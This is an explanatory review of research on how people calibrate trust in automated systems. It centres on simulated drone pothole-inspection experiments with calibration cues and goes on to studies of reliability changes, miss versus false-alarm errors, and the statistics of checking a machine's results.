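expected accuracy = manual rate × 0.86 + (1 − manual rate) × 0.50

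| Cue | People | Manual rate, good weather | Manual rate, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm | Expected accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Triangle | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Tone | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cartoon | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Written message | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

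People who received no cue hardly changed their behaviour in the storm. They left 78% of the storm checkpoints to a drone that was no better than a coin toss, and the small rise in their rate of manual inspection could easily be due to chance. People who received the written message inspected most of the storm checkpoints themselves. The difference between the two groups is large and statistically significant.

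The evidence for the other three cues, the triangle, tone and cartoon, is weaker. In each of those groups, the manual rate rose significantly when the storm came, but during the storm none had a significantly higher rate than the group without cues. These cues may have had a moderate effect that groups of about 20 people were too small to establish.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with the written message than without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. These results can both hold because each score comes from only six pictures per person. With about two potholes among them, a person's hit rate will usually be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one mistake lowers accuracy by 17 points. The formula predicts a 15-point difference between the written-message and no-cue groups, which is less than one picture in six.

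The formula predicts accuracy to within two points in every group. The written message therefore seems to have improved results simply by making people press "Manual" more often, and there is no sign that it helped them inspect better. Because the researchers set the drone's accuracy at 50%, almost anything that made people press "Manual" more often would have improved the results. The higher scores therefore add little to the evidence that people understood the drone better.

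The 86% may be slightly too high for people in general, because it includes only inspections that people chose to do themselves, and those who were good at spotting potholes may have pressed "Manual" more often. When Okamura and Yamada later had a separate group inspect every picture by eye in a similar storm, that group was right 79% of the time. With that figure, the formula gives 0.68 for the written message, still a clear improvement over the 0.56 for no cue.

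### Why the written message did best

Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked best because it was the only cue to mention the participant's choice. The other cues signaled a problem but not what to do about it. The tone may also have been hard to hear over the thunder and the drone's engine.

The triangle was hard to miss, since the published cue rates add up to an average of between three and four appearances per person in that group from the tenth checkpoint to the fifteenth. The group still pressed "Auto" 63% of the time. Among people with the written message, the share who received a cue fell from 48% at the ninth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth.

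However, the groups may have differed before the cues had any effect. If the first cues appeared after the choice at the ninth checkpoint, that choice shows how people behaved without them. At that point, 78% of the triangle group met the conditions for a cue, compared with 48% of the written-message group. Some of the written message's advantage over the triangle may therefore have come from existing differences between the groups. Okamura and Yamada don't give the corresponding figure for the group without cues.

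The experiment also can't separate the effect of a cue's content from that of its format. A recorded voice speaking the same sentence might have worked as well as the balloon, and a balloon containing only the word "Warning" might have worked no better than the triangle.

### The people who didn't finish

The analysis leaves out 78 people, 40 per cent of those who started. According to Okamura and Yamada, they accidentally flew the drone far from the checkpoints and ran out of time. Pressing "Manual" too often was probably not the cause, because the researchers' planning times allow 375 seconds to inspect 15 checkpoints by eye, including the flights between them, and participants had 510 seconds.

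The paper does not report how many people started in each group. If all five groups began with about 39 people, the written-message group lost ten and the triangle group lost 21. Losses that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 100, so the cues might have influenced who finished. But if the simulator randomly assigned each person to a group separately, the groups could have started with different numbers, and the final sizes would not be unusual.

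This problem affects the comparison between the written message and no cue less than it affects the other comparisons, because those two groups ended with 29 and 28 people. Different sorts of people may still have dropped out of each group, though. The results also describe only people who could keep a drone on course while inspecting a road. People who struggled to steer may have had the most reason to leave the inspection to the machine, and overworked operators are in a similar position.

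### Over-trust or saving time

Participants may have pressed "Auto" in the storm because it was quicker, not because they thought the drone was more accurate. The time limit allowed only about 14 manual inspections, so they had to rely on the drone for some inspections.

However, operators could have avoided most of that reliance during the storm. An operator who left the first six checkpoints to the drone could have inspected 14 of the 16 storm checkpoints by eye, a manual rate of 0.88. The group without cues had a manual rate of 0.22.

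The time limit alone can't explain such a large gap, but participants didn't know the researchers' planning times, so they couldn't plan this precisely. They saw a countdown clock and the number of checkpoints left to inspect. Pressing "Auto" to be safe would have been sensible, especially in a task that so many people failed to finish.

Okamura and Yamada reply that saving time can't have mattered very much, because people with cues pressed "Manual" more often even though it took longer. This shows that a cue can outweigh the wish to save time, but it doesn't explain why people without cues pressed "Auto". Those people may have been saving time because nothing had suggested that accuracy was at risk.

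People may have underrated themselves rather than overrated the drone. The instructions said that inspection by eye was usually 75% accurate, but didn't say whether that applied in a storm. Someone looking at a dark, foggy screen could reasonably have thought they would do no better than the drone. The experiment measured neither trust in the drone nor self-confidence, so it can't distinguish between these mistakes.

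### Weather that changes twice

In their other pothole experiment, Okamura and Yamada tested whether a cue also helps people who rely on the drone too little. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints each, and the weather changed after every eight. For about half the participants, it went from good to stormy and back to good. For the others, it went from stormy to good and back to stormy. The drone was again right only half the time in the storm.

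Within each weather order, some people saw only the reliability display and others also saw the written message. The message now appeared both when people relied on the drone too often in the storm and when they inspected by eye too often in good weather. The table shows how often people inspected by eye.

| Weather and cue | People | First eight | Second eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
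| Good, bad, good; no cue | 17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Good, bad, good; cue | 18 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Bad, good, bad; no cue | 21 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Bad, good, bad; cue | 14 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

When the weather started out good, people without the cue again hardly reacted to the storm. People with the cue inspected half the storm checkpoints by eye, then went back to relying on the drone when the weather cleared.

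The people who started in a storm behaved differently. Even without a cue, they inspected 46% of checkpoints by eye during the first eight, 32% when the weather improved and 63% when the storm returned. The last increase was statistically significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 checkpoints may have been enough for these people to learn how the drone and the weather worked. A cue may therefore mainly help people learn sooner what they would learn anyway, which would still be valuable if it kept someone from missing a dangerous pothole in the first storm.

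The two weather-order groups also received different instructions, which confounds the comparison between them. In his dissertation, Okamura reports that people who started in good weather read that the drone's reliability was "almost perfect, close to 100%", while those who started in the storm read only that automatic inspection was accurate. The stronger wording may partly explain why people who started in good weather relied on the drone so much in their first storm.

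Participants were under much less time pressure in this experiment, with 20 minutes for a task that took them about nine on average. Those who met the storm after good weather and had no cue still left 72% of the storm checkpoints to the drone, so the tight deadline in the earlier experiment was probably not the main reason for such reliance. Participants still had some reason to hurry, because they read on the instruction screen, which Okamura reproduces, that their score would depend on both completion time and correctness. The screen did not show how much each was worth.

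### Comparing people with and without the cue

Okamura and Yamada tested each of the four groups separately. In both weather orders, people with the cue changed their manual rate significantly when the weather first changed, but people without it did not. The researchers concluded that the cue had helped with both over-trust and under-trust.

This conclusion does not follow from those tests. Suppose the manual rate falls by 20 points in one group and 15 in another, and a fall must be at least 18 points to be statistically significant. Only the first fall is significant, but the five-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. To find out whether the cue made a difference, the researchers needed to compare people who had it with people who didn't.

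In the storm that followed good weather, the manual rate was 22 points higher with the cue than without it. The standard error of that difference, which indicates how far it is likely to be off by chance, is about 11 points, roughly estimated from the published figures. The difference is therefore about two standard errors, the usual borderline for significance. The larger difference in the earlier experiment makes this result more convincing.

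The evidence on under-trust is much weaker. When good weather followed a storm, the manual rate fell by 23 points with the cue and by 14 without it. The nine-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 13 points. The cue may have helped people return to the drone, but the groups of 14 and 21 people were too small to show that it did.

Okamura and Yamada also conclude that people with the cue performed "better and more robustly". When the storm followed good weather, d′ fell from 1.67 to 1.02 without the cue, and only from 1.46 to 1.29 with it. But people with the cue started with a lower d′, so it had less room to fall. Okamura's dissertation gives slightly different figures for the storm, 1.12 without the cue and 1.25 with it. With those figures, the difference between the groups is smaller than its standard error.

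Even if the cue did change behaviour, the practical benefit was small in such a short storm. People with the cue inspected about 1.8 more of the eight storm checkpoints by eye. Since people were about 29 percentage points more accurate than the drone, this would give them about half an extra correct answer. In the single-storm experiment, the corresponding gain from the written message was nearly one correct answer in six.

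### When relying too little is barely a mistake

Pressing "Manual" in good weather reduced accuracy much less than pressing "Auto" in the storm. In good weather, the separate group that inspected every picture by eye was only five points less accurate than the drone. An average participant who inspected all eight good-weather checkpoints by eye would therefore get less than half an answer fewer correct than one who relied on the drone.

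Pressing "Manual" may not have been a mistake for some participants. The scores of the separate group had a standard deviation of 15 points. Part of that spread is chance, because each person inspected only a limited number of pictures, but some people were probably better than the drone even in good weather. They would still have seen a message that pressing "Manual" might not be a good idea, because the software used a group average to identify mistakes. This method works well when the difference between person and machine is 29 points and less well when it is five.

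### What the experiments show about the display

People in both experiments could see the reliability display at all times, but those who got no cue barely changed their behaviour in a first storm that followed good weather. Okamura and Yamada conclude that continuously showing a machine's reliability is not always enough for people to calibrate their trust. In a later article in *IEEE Access*, they conclude that showing a cue when needed helps people calibrate their trust more effectively than the traditional approach of keeping the system transparent (Okamura and Yamada, 2020).

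The two pothole experiments support the more modest claim. Every group had the display, so the experiments compare the display alone with the display plus a cue. They don't show how much the display helped, or how well a cue would work without it. Without the display, people might have pressed "Manual" even less. Some people may also have ignored the display until the cue made them wonder what was wrong.

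The experiments also didn't test whether the timing of the cue matters. That would have required a group that saw the same message at other times, such as at every checkpoint or once when the storm began. A single message at the seventh checkpoint might have worked just as well, without any monitoring of people's choices.

Okamura and Yamada argue that people who over-trust a machine can get stuck, because they need new evidence to change their minds and can't get it without first changing their behaviour. This only partly fits their simulator, because participants who pressed "Auto" saw the picture as well as the drone's answer, and could sometimes see that the drone had missed a pothole. But they couldn't find out how well they would do judging the pictures on their own.

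People who pressed "Manual" never saw the drone's answer, so they could tell that it was doing well again only from the weather and the display. If this lack of evidence were the main problem, people should find it harder to recover from under-trust than from over-trust. The experiment with changing weather is too small to test this, and differences in its instructions would confound the comparison.

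### Steering the drone

In the steering experiment in Okamura's dissertation, people relied too little on the drone's autopilot. Participants followed a 10 km course in good weather, then a storm, then good weather again. The autopilot flew the drone, but participants could take over at any time with the cursor keys. It took control back if they pressed no key for 1.5 seconds.

The autopilot's success rate was 93% in the first stretch of good weather, 69% in the storm and 91% after it. Twenty other people steered the whole course by hand, and their success rate was about 80% in all three periods. As with the potholes, the machine did better than people in good weather and worse in the storm.

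Steering is continuous, so the software couldn't assess one choice at a time. Instead, it checked every 0.12 seconds whether the person or the autopilot was in control and averaged the results over the previous 12 seconds. If the autopilot had been in control for more than half of that time, the software counted this as reliance. It then showed a message if the other form of control was better.

Okamura recruited 36 people and excluded four who had strayed far from the course. The 17 without cues steered by hand 67% of the time in the first stretch of good weather, 69% in the storm and 57% afterwards. For the 15 with cues, the figures were 51%, 74% and 48%. Only the people with cues changed their behaviour significantly, but Okamura again tested the two groups separately. The gap between the groups was largest in the first stretch of good weather, at just under two standard errors.

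People without cues also strayed further from the middle of the course, averaging 3.51 metres away compared with 2.39 metres for people with cues. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The autopilot by itself averaged 2.72 metres, so people without cues may have made its flying worse by intervening.

These people may have taken over so readily, while people inspecting potholes left so much to the drone, because its mistakes were easier to see. A pilot can see the drone drifting towards the edge of the course and correct it at once. When the drone misses a pothole, the operator can tell only by finding it in the picture. In a questionnaire after the flight, 40% of participants said they had taken over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Okamura concludes that the drone's behaviour influenced their trust more than the display did.

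The comparison is inexact, however, because taking over from the autopilot needs only a tap on a key, whereas pressing "Manual" commits the operator to inspecting a picture. Each tap also counted as up to 1.5 seconds of manual control, so someone who made frequent small corrections could seem to reject the autopilot almost completely. Some of the apparent under-trust may have been ordinary caution by people who thought the autopilot flew well but wanted to help steer round the bends.

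### Did people recalibrate or obey?

Participants who pressed "Manual" after a cue might have realised that the drone was struggling in the storm, or they might have taken the message as an instruction. With only two buttons, "This choice might not be a good idea" is very close to "Press the other one". Okamura was aware of this risk and worded the message in the steering experiment indirectly, so that people would reconsider their choice instead of following the message blindly. But that message, "Choosing AUTO / MANUAL might not be appropriate", still left only one alternative.

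The manual rates can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that people will press "Manual" more often in the storm. The cue rates in Okamura's dissertation are more informative because they show how often people received a cue at each stage, and so how often they were still making unwise choices.

For people who started in the storm, the cue rate averaged 50% over the third to fifth checkpoints, but only 21% at the corresponding stage when the storm returned. Most of them must have pressed "Manual" at the start of the second storm without waiting for a new message. When good weather followed the storm, the people with the cue also mostly went back to the drone without being told to. Their cue rate at the start of that period was 19%, although the last messages they had seen in the storm had warned them against pressing "Auto".

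This suggests that many people had learned to connect the weather or the display with the better choice. It doesn't show that the cue taught them this, because people without it also pressed "Manual" much more often in their second storm. It also doesn't show that their trust had become accurate, because someone could learn the rule "Manual in storms" without knowing whether the drone was then right 50% or 70% of the time. That rule is good enough for choosing between two buttons, but it would fail if the drone got better at seeing through rain.

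A direct test would show the message in good weather to people who had rightly pressed "Auto". Those who understood when the drone was reliable could look at the clear sky and the display and press "Auto" again, while those who were following instructions would switch to "Manual".

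## What moves trust: changing reliability and kinds of error

The drone experiments did not settle whether people rely on a machine differently when they first use it in bad weather. Other researchers have tested the effect of order more directly by giving people machines that get steadily better or worse.

### Machines that improve or deteriorate

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had 98 people judge whether soil samples were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each sample was 51% one colour and 49% the other, and appeared for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its answer first. Over 300 samples, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of 10 percentage points. Participants knew the aid's accuracy could vary from site to site, but never learned how accurate it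 was or whether their own answers were right. They rated their trust after every ten samples.

Trust stayed high at first when the aid got worse, then fell. It also fell when the aid got better, and was still low when the aid had become perfect. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable. Their trust grew as the aid improved and levelled off once the aid was 100% reliable.

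Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty regaining trust after an early experience with a poor machine, and recommend introducing machines only when they are reasonably reliable. But during the first 50 samples, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the other group had trusted the 50% aid, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the poorer machine made a worse first impression. The researchers also recruited the 70% group separately, so it may have differed from the others in other ways. Since trust fell in both groups of the first experiment, some of the fall may have come from doing a long, dull task without feedback.

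Two later studies from the same laboratory found that trust barely changed with the aid's reliability. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 online participants who did the same task but answered once before seeing the aid's answer and once after. Their trust did not change significantly, whether the aid got better or worse. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then told another 80 people the right answer after every sample. Trust still didn't follow reliability, but the group that had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout. With feedback, people may have formed an opinion during the first block and then kept it.

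People can judge a machine's reliability quite well in other circumstances. Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017, *User Trust Dynamics*) had 21 people in a simulated glass factory decide whether to pass each glass or examine it. They saw only a warning light before each decision and learned the glass's true condition afterwards. They judged 30 glasses with each of four machines, which were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. By the last five glasses, average trust lined up almost perfectly with accuracy. Trust had settled after 13 glasses with the perfect machine and after 20 to 26 with the others.

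Yu and colleagues told people that each block brought a different machine, which gave them a reason to judge it afresh, whereas the soil aid stayed the same throughout. Fog may change a drone's accuracy as much as replacing its software, but the operator still sees the same drone and may carry over an opinion formed in sunshine. The glass inspectors also had only the light to go by, so they may have paid it closer attention.

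People's trust in one machine can also affect their trust in another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two simulated drones at once, and an unreliable drone reduced both their trust in a perfectly reliable one and their use of it. In Muir and Moray's pasteurization plant, by contrast, distrust of one component did not spread to the others. Distrust may spread more readily between machines of the same kind. If so, one drone with a dirty lens could make an operator distrust the whole fleet.

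### Whether behaviour follows reliability more closely

Holland and colleagues also measured how often participants switched answers when their first answer differed from the aid's, which they call "dependence". Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid was getting better and fell by about 3 when it was getting worse, while reliability changed by 10. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant by itself. Behaviour therefore followed reliability more closely than trust did, but still only weakly.

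Even this modest result doesn't show that people noticed the change, because the measure can rise with reliability on its own. Take a participant who is right 80% of the time before seeing the aid's answer. When the two disagree, she switches in 50% of the cases where she was wrong but in only 30% of those where she was right, because she tends to feel surer of her right answers. If the aid is right half the time at random, she is the one who is right in 80% of their disagreements, and her dependence is

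0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 34%

If the aid is always right, she and the aid disagree only about samples she got wrong, and her dependence is 50%. That is a rise of 16 points, although she treats the aid exactly as before. The changes Holland and colleagues observed over the six blocks add up to about 10 points upwards and 15 downwards.

In the groups whose aid ranged from 50% to 100% reliable, the accuracy of people's final answers also followed the aid's reliability. This, too, would happen if people gave the aid's answers a fixed weight. In the group that started with an aid that was 70% reliable, accuracy fluctuated between 80% and 85%, even though the aid's reliability rose to 100% and people came to trust it more.

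A drone operator who has to choose "Auto" or "Manual" in advance does not adjust automatically in this way, because she has no disagreement to react to. She will keep choosing as before unless she notices that something has changed.

### How much one failure counts

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment that tracked trust from one item to the next. Seventy-five people looked at pairs of pictures and tried to pick the one they had seen earlier. For each pair, they chose, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The table shows the average change in trust.

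| Aid | First choice | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Yu and colleagues also found that failures affected trust more than successes did. Researchers often call this a negativity bias, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people may expect machines to be flawless and so react strongly when they aren't.

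Trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success, but much of this difference follows from how often the machine succeeds. A machine that is right 80% of the time succeeds four times for every failure. If each failure lowered trust only as much as each success raised it, trust would climb to the top of the scale. For trust to level off below the top, it has to fall about four times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. A drop three times as large as the rise is therefore not evidence that people overreact to failures.

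The table also shows what the researchers call a contrast effect. Trust rose more when the aid was right about a picture the person had got wrong (+1.9) than when both were right (+1.2). It fell somewhat more when the aid was wrong about a picture the person had got right than when both were wrong, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. This effect can be sensible, although the researchers count it as a departure from rationality. A picture the person got wrong was probably hard, and success on a hard picture is better evidence of a machine's ability than success on an easy one.

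Outcome bias is harder to defend. When the person's first choice was right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person switched to the wrong picture, but by only 3.7 if the person kept the right one. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. In road inspection, an operator might forgive a drone for missing a pothole that she spotted herself but lose trust in it over an identical miss that damaged a car, even though both misses are equally good reasons to check the drone's next results.

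### The evidence trap

In all these experiments on single successes and failures, people got feedback after each item. An operator at work gets feedback only on the results that somebody checks, and her own choices affect which results get checked.

She is like a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds, a situation statisticians call a bandit problem. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so each choice affects what she knows later as well as what she wins now. If she overrates a machine, she keeps playing it and finds out from her losses, but if she underrates it, she stops playing and never finds out.

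An inspection operator can keep trusting or distrusting a machine after its reliability has changed. If she inspects by eye without using the machine, she won't learn that it has recovered when the fog lifts, and if she accepts its results without checking them, she won't notice its failures when fog comes in. She also can't tell how accurate her own inspections are unless someone checks them.

Checked results are the way out, and a simple calculation shows how many she needs. An operator who is right 75% of the time by eye sees fog coming in. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the fog has reduced the drone's accuracy from 90% to 50%, and a 90% chance that it has made no difference. A colleague on the road then checks the drone's results one by one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each checked result multiplies the odds that the drone has got worse by a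 fixed number:

after a wrong result: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

after a right result: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56

Her estimate of the drone's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.4 × the chance that it has got worse. "Manual" becomes the better choice when this estimate drops below 75%, which happens when the chance exceeds 37.5%. The table covers eight checks of a drone that now gets every second picture wrong.

| Checked results | Latest result | Chance that the drone has got worse | Estimated accuracy | Better choice |
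|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | 86% | Auto |
| 1 | Right | 6% | 88% | Auto |
| 2 | Wrong | 24% | 81% | Auto |
| 3 | Right | 15% | 84% | Auto |
| 4 | Wrong | 46% | 72% | Manual |
| 5 | Right | 32% | 77% | Auto |
| 6 | Wrong | 70% | 62% | Manual |
| 7 | Right | 57% | 67% | Manual |
| 8 | Wrong | 87% | 55% | Manual |

In practice, the right and wrong results would come in random order. If the drone's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the operator has a 69% chance of getting good reason to switch within four checks and an 88% chance within eight. If it is still right 90% of the time, she has about a 7% chance of switching by mistake within eight checks. So four to eight checked results are usually enough to reveal a drop this large. Without any checks, her estimate stays at 86% for as long as the fog lasts.

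Checking is harder if she can only compare the drone's judgments with her own. She is wrong a quarter of the time, so a disagreement may be her mistake. If her mistakes and the drone's are unrelated, they will disagree about 30% of pictures when the drone is 90% accurate and 50% when it is 50% accurate. Each comparison then gives her only about a sixth as much information as a check on the road. She would need roughly 20 comparisons on average instead of about five, but the single storm in Okamura and Yamada's simulator lasted only 16 checkpoints.

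This may also help explain why Rittenberg and colleagues found that the aid's reliability affected trust more when people felt more confident in their own judgement. Someone who trusts her own reading of a sample can treat a disagreement as the aid's mistake, while someone who is unsure learns little about the aid from it.

An operator who has stopped using the drone has to try it while it still seems the worse choice to find out whether it has recovered. Suppose she has been inspecting by eye in a storm, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the drone's accuracy is back to 90% and a 70% chance that it is still 50%. Her estimate of its accuracy is then 62%, so "Manual" is better for the next checkpoint. If she gives the drone five checkpoints and has the results checked, she can expect about 0.65 fewer correct answers than if she inspected them by eye. If it gets all five right, she has good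 reason to use it from then on.

Whether the trial is worth it depends on how much work remains. She can expect what she learns to gain her about two correct answers if another 95 checkpoints follow, but only about a tenth of one if another five follow, which is much less than she gives up by running the trial. Someone who never returns to the drone during a short experiment may be making a sensible choice, even if the same habit would be wasteful over a whole season.

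### How quickly people notice a drop

People can learn how reliable a system is much more slowly than the calculation implies, even when they see every result. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right.

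Strickland and colleagues compared several formulas for how the estimates changed. A simple one is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where the result is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong advice, and α sets the speed of learning. The formula that fit best in seven of the eight experimental groups combines a slow estimate and a fast one. A person normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold. This allows a person to ignore the odd mistake but react to a cluster of them.

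In one group, the adviser's reliability dropped from 90% to 50% without warning. The average α there was 0.02 for the slow estimate and 0.11 for the fast one. At these values, a slow estimate starting at 90% would typically take about 24 checked results to fall below 75%, and a fast one about five. People varied a great deal. Of the students in this group whose answers clearly fitted one formula best, 26% fitted the one with no learning. The researchers had told everyone in advance that the adviser's past record was 90%, which may have made some of them slow to believe otherwise.

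Smaller drops in reliability are harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses data from 60 people whose aid lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points of reliability without warning. People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer. After 80 to 100 trials, the loss at which people were as likely as not to report a failure was larger for an aid that had started at 90% reliability than for one that had started at 75%.

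Statistically, the better aid's decline should be easier to detect. A 10-point drop in reliability doubles its mistakes from 10 to 20 in 100, while the other aid's rise only from 25 to 35. But people may pay less attention to a machine with a good record, or dismiss its first few mistakes as bad luck. Inspection software usually has a good record before conditions change.

### Different errors at the same accuracy

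How people react to a machine also depends on whether it reports defects that aren't there or misses defects that are. Jiang, Bingham and colleagues (2002), in *A visual inspection simulator for hybrid environments*, described a simulated circuit-board inspection that a person, a machine or both together could do. In a later study of such "hybrid" inspection by the same research group, *Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system*, Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues (2004) found that trust depended on the type of error the system made. They suggest using people's trust ratings and the system's properties together to predict how people will divide the work with it.

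Master, Jiang and colleagues (2005), in *Measurement of trust over time in hybrid inspection systems*, compared three systems. In signal detection theory, a "risky" system reports defects on weak evidence and so raises more false alarms, a "conservative" one requires strong evidence and so misses more defects, and a "neutral" one has no bias in either direction. Trust changed significantly over time with the risky and conservative systems but not with the neutral one, perhaps because people needed time to discover a system's bias.

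Master and colleagues also examined which qualities best predicted overall trust. Faith was among the predictors throughout for the conservative and risky systems, and predictability also became a predictor later for the conservative one. Competence mattered most for the risky system and reliability for the neutral one. These qualities overlap, as they did in the pasteurization studies that failed to replicate, so the exact pattern deserves little weight.

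A study of sonar images shows why a machine's bias toward false alarms or misses matters even if its accuracy stays the same. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 students look for mines on the seabed, using software that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Half the images contained one. The software was 83% accurate in both settings, with a d′ of about 2, but one setting produced twice as many false alarms as the other and fewer than half as many misses.

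| Setting | Mines found (of 50) | Misses | False alarms (of 50) | Accuracy | Boxed images with a mine in them | Unboxed images without a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 11 | 6 | 83% | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 45 | 5 | 12 | 83% | 79% | 88% |

(The column for boxed images assumes that each box on an image with a mine marks the mine.)

A well-calibrated operator would give both settings the same overall rating, but would be more suspicious of boxes in one and of their absence in the other. The students' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the settings. Their answers depended on whether the researchers had told them about the false-alarm rate. Students who didn't know it said "mine" more readily under the setting where the software did too, although mines were no more common there. Students who knew it answered in much the same way under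 both settings.

The informed students also trusted the software more, even though they had just heard that it would raise false alarms on 12% or 24% of the empty images. One explanation is that people forgive mistakes they expect. Another is that the instructions attributed the false alarms to a deliberate setting that also affected how many mines the software found, so the false alarms looked less like incompetence. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

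The software gave the students little help in either case. After practice, they were 84% accurate alone and 81% to 82% accurate with the software. With the setting that raised more false alarms, their sensitivity was significantly lower than it was without the software.

### Acting on a report and trusting silence

In research on alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on as normal when it doesn't. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than choosing to let a machine do an inspection. A person can comply with a smoke detector every time it sounds but not rely on it, for example by walking round the house to check for smoke while it is silent.

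Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. They made the aid's misses and false alarms equally noticeable, because earlier studies had left open whether people reacted to the type of error or just to how obvious it was. Both kinds of error then reduced trust by about the same amount, but they affected behaviour differently. People complied more with warnings from an aid that tended to miss collisions than from one that tended to raise false alarms, and they relied more on the aid prone to false alarms when it was silent.

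*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, explains that one version of the aid was perfect and the others were 70% reliable. Trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect version. In the statistical analysis, lower trust helped explain why people complied less with the warnings, but not why they relied less on the aid's silence. Yamani notes that an error rate of about 30% is unrealistically high.

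Such behaviour is mostly sensible, since false alarms make a warning less credible and misses make the absence of one less credible. A single trust rating can therefore hide the change that matters. If fog makes a drone miss more potholes while clearer light on the road reduces its false alarms, an operator's overall trust could rightly stay the same even though a "no pothole" result has become much less believable.

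### Why misses go unnoticed

Outside such an experiment, false alarms are usually easier to notice than misses. A false alarm marks a specific place, and one look there may be enough to reject it. To discover a miss, a person has to search the whole picture for something the machine did not flag.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of misses and false alarms in a series of experiments with a simulated detector. People searched pictures of ten shapes for a perfect T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. The detector drew a box around the shape it identified as the T, or no box if it found none. People did much worse when the detector missed the T than when it boxed a shape in a picture with no T. They were also less likely to notice errors when the detector was very accurate overall.

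Asking people to look out for errors had limited effects. Telling them that one type of picture was more important made little difference to how well they spotted false alarms, but they got better at finding missed Ts when the instructions emphasised correctly classifying pictures without a T. Matzen and colleagues had expected this, because such instructions direct attention to the pictures without boxes.

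Medical images pose a similar problem. *The message matters* reports experiments in which participants searching for cancer with a computer aid missed more cancers when the aid recommended "No Recall" than when it recommended "Recall". A wrong "No Recall" gave them a reason to stop looking when there was still a cancer to find.

The way organisations use inspection results adds to the imbalance. When a drone reports a pothole, a repair crew goes to check, but nobody goes when it reports nothing. Routine work therefore exposes false alarms, while misses stay hidden until a driver hits the pothole or somebody inspects the road again, which makes the evidence trap much worse for misses.

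### What bad conditions do to each kind of error

Bad conditions can increase either kind of error. Darkness and blur mainly cause misses, while reflections in the rain or a change in factory lighting can cause false alarms.

The table gives an invented example of a drone that is 90% accurate in clear weather and 75% accurate in fog and in rain. In each condition, it inspects 100 pictures, 30 of which show a pothole.

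| | Clear | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes found | 27 | 12 | 27 |
| Potholes missed | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| False alarms | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Total reports | 34 | 19 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Missed potholes among pictures with no report | 3 of 66 | 18 of 81 | 3 of 51 |

In rain, crews would make 22 wasted trips instead of the 7 they make in clear weather, and would soon complain. In fog, they would still make 7, and the only visible change would be a drop in reports from 34 to 19, which an operator could easily take as a sign that the road was in good condition. Rain therefore reduces trust more than fog does, even if missed potholes are serious enough that fog does more harm.

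To find out whether fog is making the drone miss potholes, an operator has to check pictures for which it reported nothing. In this example, an average of about two in ten such pictures would contain a missed pothole, compared with one in 22 in clear weather. Finding a missed pothole takes far more checking on a well-kept road. If only 10 in 1,000 pictures show a pothole, and the drone's miss and false-alarm rates are the same as in the foggy example, about one in 150 pictures without a report contains a missed pothole. An operator checking ten pictures a day would need about three weeks to find the first one, long after the fog had lifted.

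## Whether displays and warnings help people adjust

An operator who can find missed potholes only by checking pictures may learn weeks too late that the drone has become less accurate. Designers have tried three ways to tell operators sooner: a continuous reliability display, a confidence score for each item, and a calibration cue that appears only when the operator's choices look unwise.

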